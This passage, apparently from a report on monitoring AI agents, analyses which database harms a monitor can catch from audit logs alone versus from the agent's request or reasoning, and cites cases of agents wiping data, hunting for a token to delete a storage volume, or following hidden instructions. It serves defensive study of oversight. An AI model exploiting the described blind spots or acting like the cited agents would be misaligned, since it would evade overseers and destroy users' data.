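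### Database harms that need a purpose

A monitor can identify some database harms from the statement and a little knowledge of the system, but for others it can't do better than chance without seeing the request.

| Harm | What the log shows | What else the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a production table | The command and the table | Whether anyone approved the deletion |
| Bulk export by a customer-service agent | Far more rows than one customer's case requires, if the log counts rows | Usually nothing |
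| Bulk export by an analyst agent | A large read, like many others | The request and where the data went |
| Reading one customer's record out of curiosity or for an attacker | A routine lookup | A request about that customer |
| Opening the wrong patient's record | A routine lookup | The patient named in the request |

The limit for routine lookups follows from the formulas. Suppose an agent opens customer 4127's record once to answer a support request and once for an attacker, and the log entries look the same. A monitor that reads only the log has to treat them alike, so for such queries its detection rate equals its false positive rate (*d* = *f*). Its g-mean² is then *d*(1 − *d*), which is never more than 0.25. Its precision is

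*dh* / (*dh* + *d*(1 − *h*)) = *h*.

A flagged lookup is harmful with probability *h*, which is also the share of all these lookups that are harmful, so the analyst learns nothing new from an alarm. Using a more capable model as the monitor wouldn't help, because the log contains nothing that distinguishes harmful lookups from harmless ones.

Whether the agent's reasoning supplies the missing purpose depends on what went wrong. If the agent is following a hidden instruction, its reasoning may well mention it. If the agent has confused two patients, it will probably write that it has found the right one, though the user's request would reveal the mistake. In the Supabase case, the reasoning may have described a harmless comparison of schemas, because the agent apparently didn't expect the command to wipe anything. The wipe would still appear in the database log.

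Reasoning can also give an earlier warning than a log. If the PocketOS agent wrote down its plan to delete the storage volume before it searched for a token, a monitor that read the plan could have stopped the deletion. But many companies can't run such a monitor, because some AI providers don't reveal their models' full reasoning.

None of these comparisons tested a database's audit log. The action-only monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic read the agent's side of the exchange, including the commands it sent. A database log doesn't record the agent's work with other tools, but it does record the SQL that those commands produced, which can be more informative than the commands, as in the Supabase case.

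An alarm from the database can also prompt a closer look at the agent's reasoning. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had finished, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with their original reasoning still available to them. This made the models easier to monitor, but it helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply. An investigator who asks an agent why it opened customer 4127's record should therefore read the reasoning behind its answer as well as the answer.
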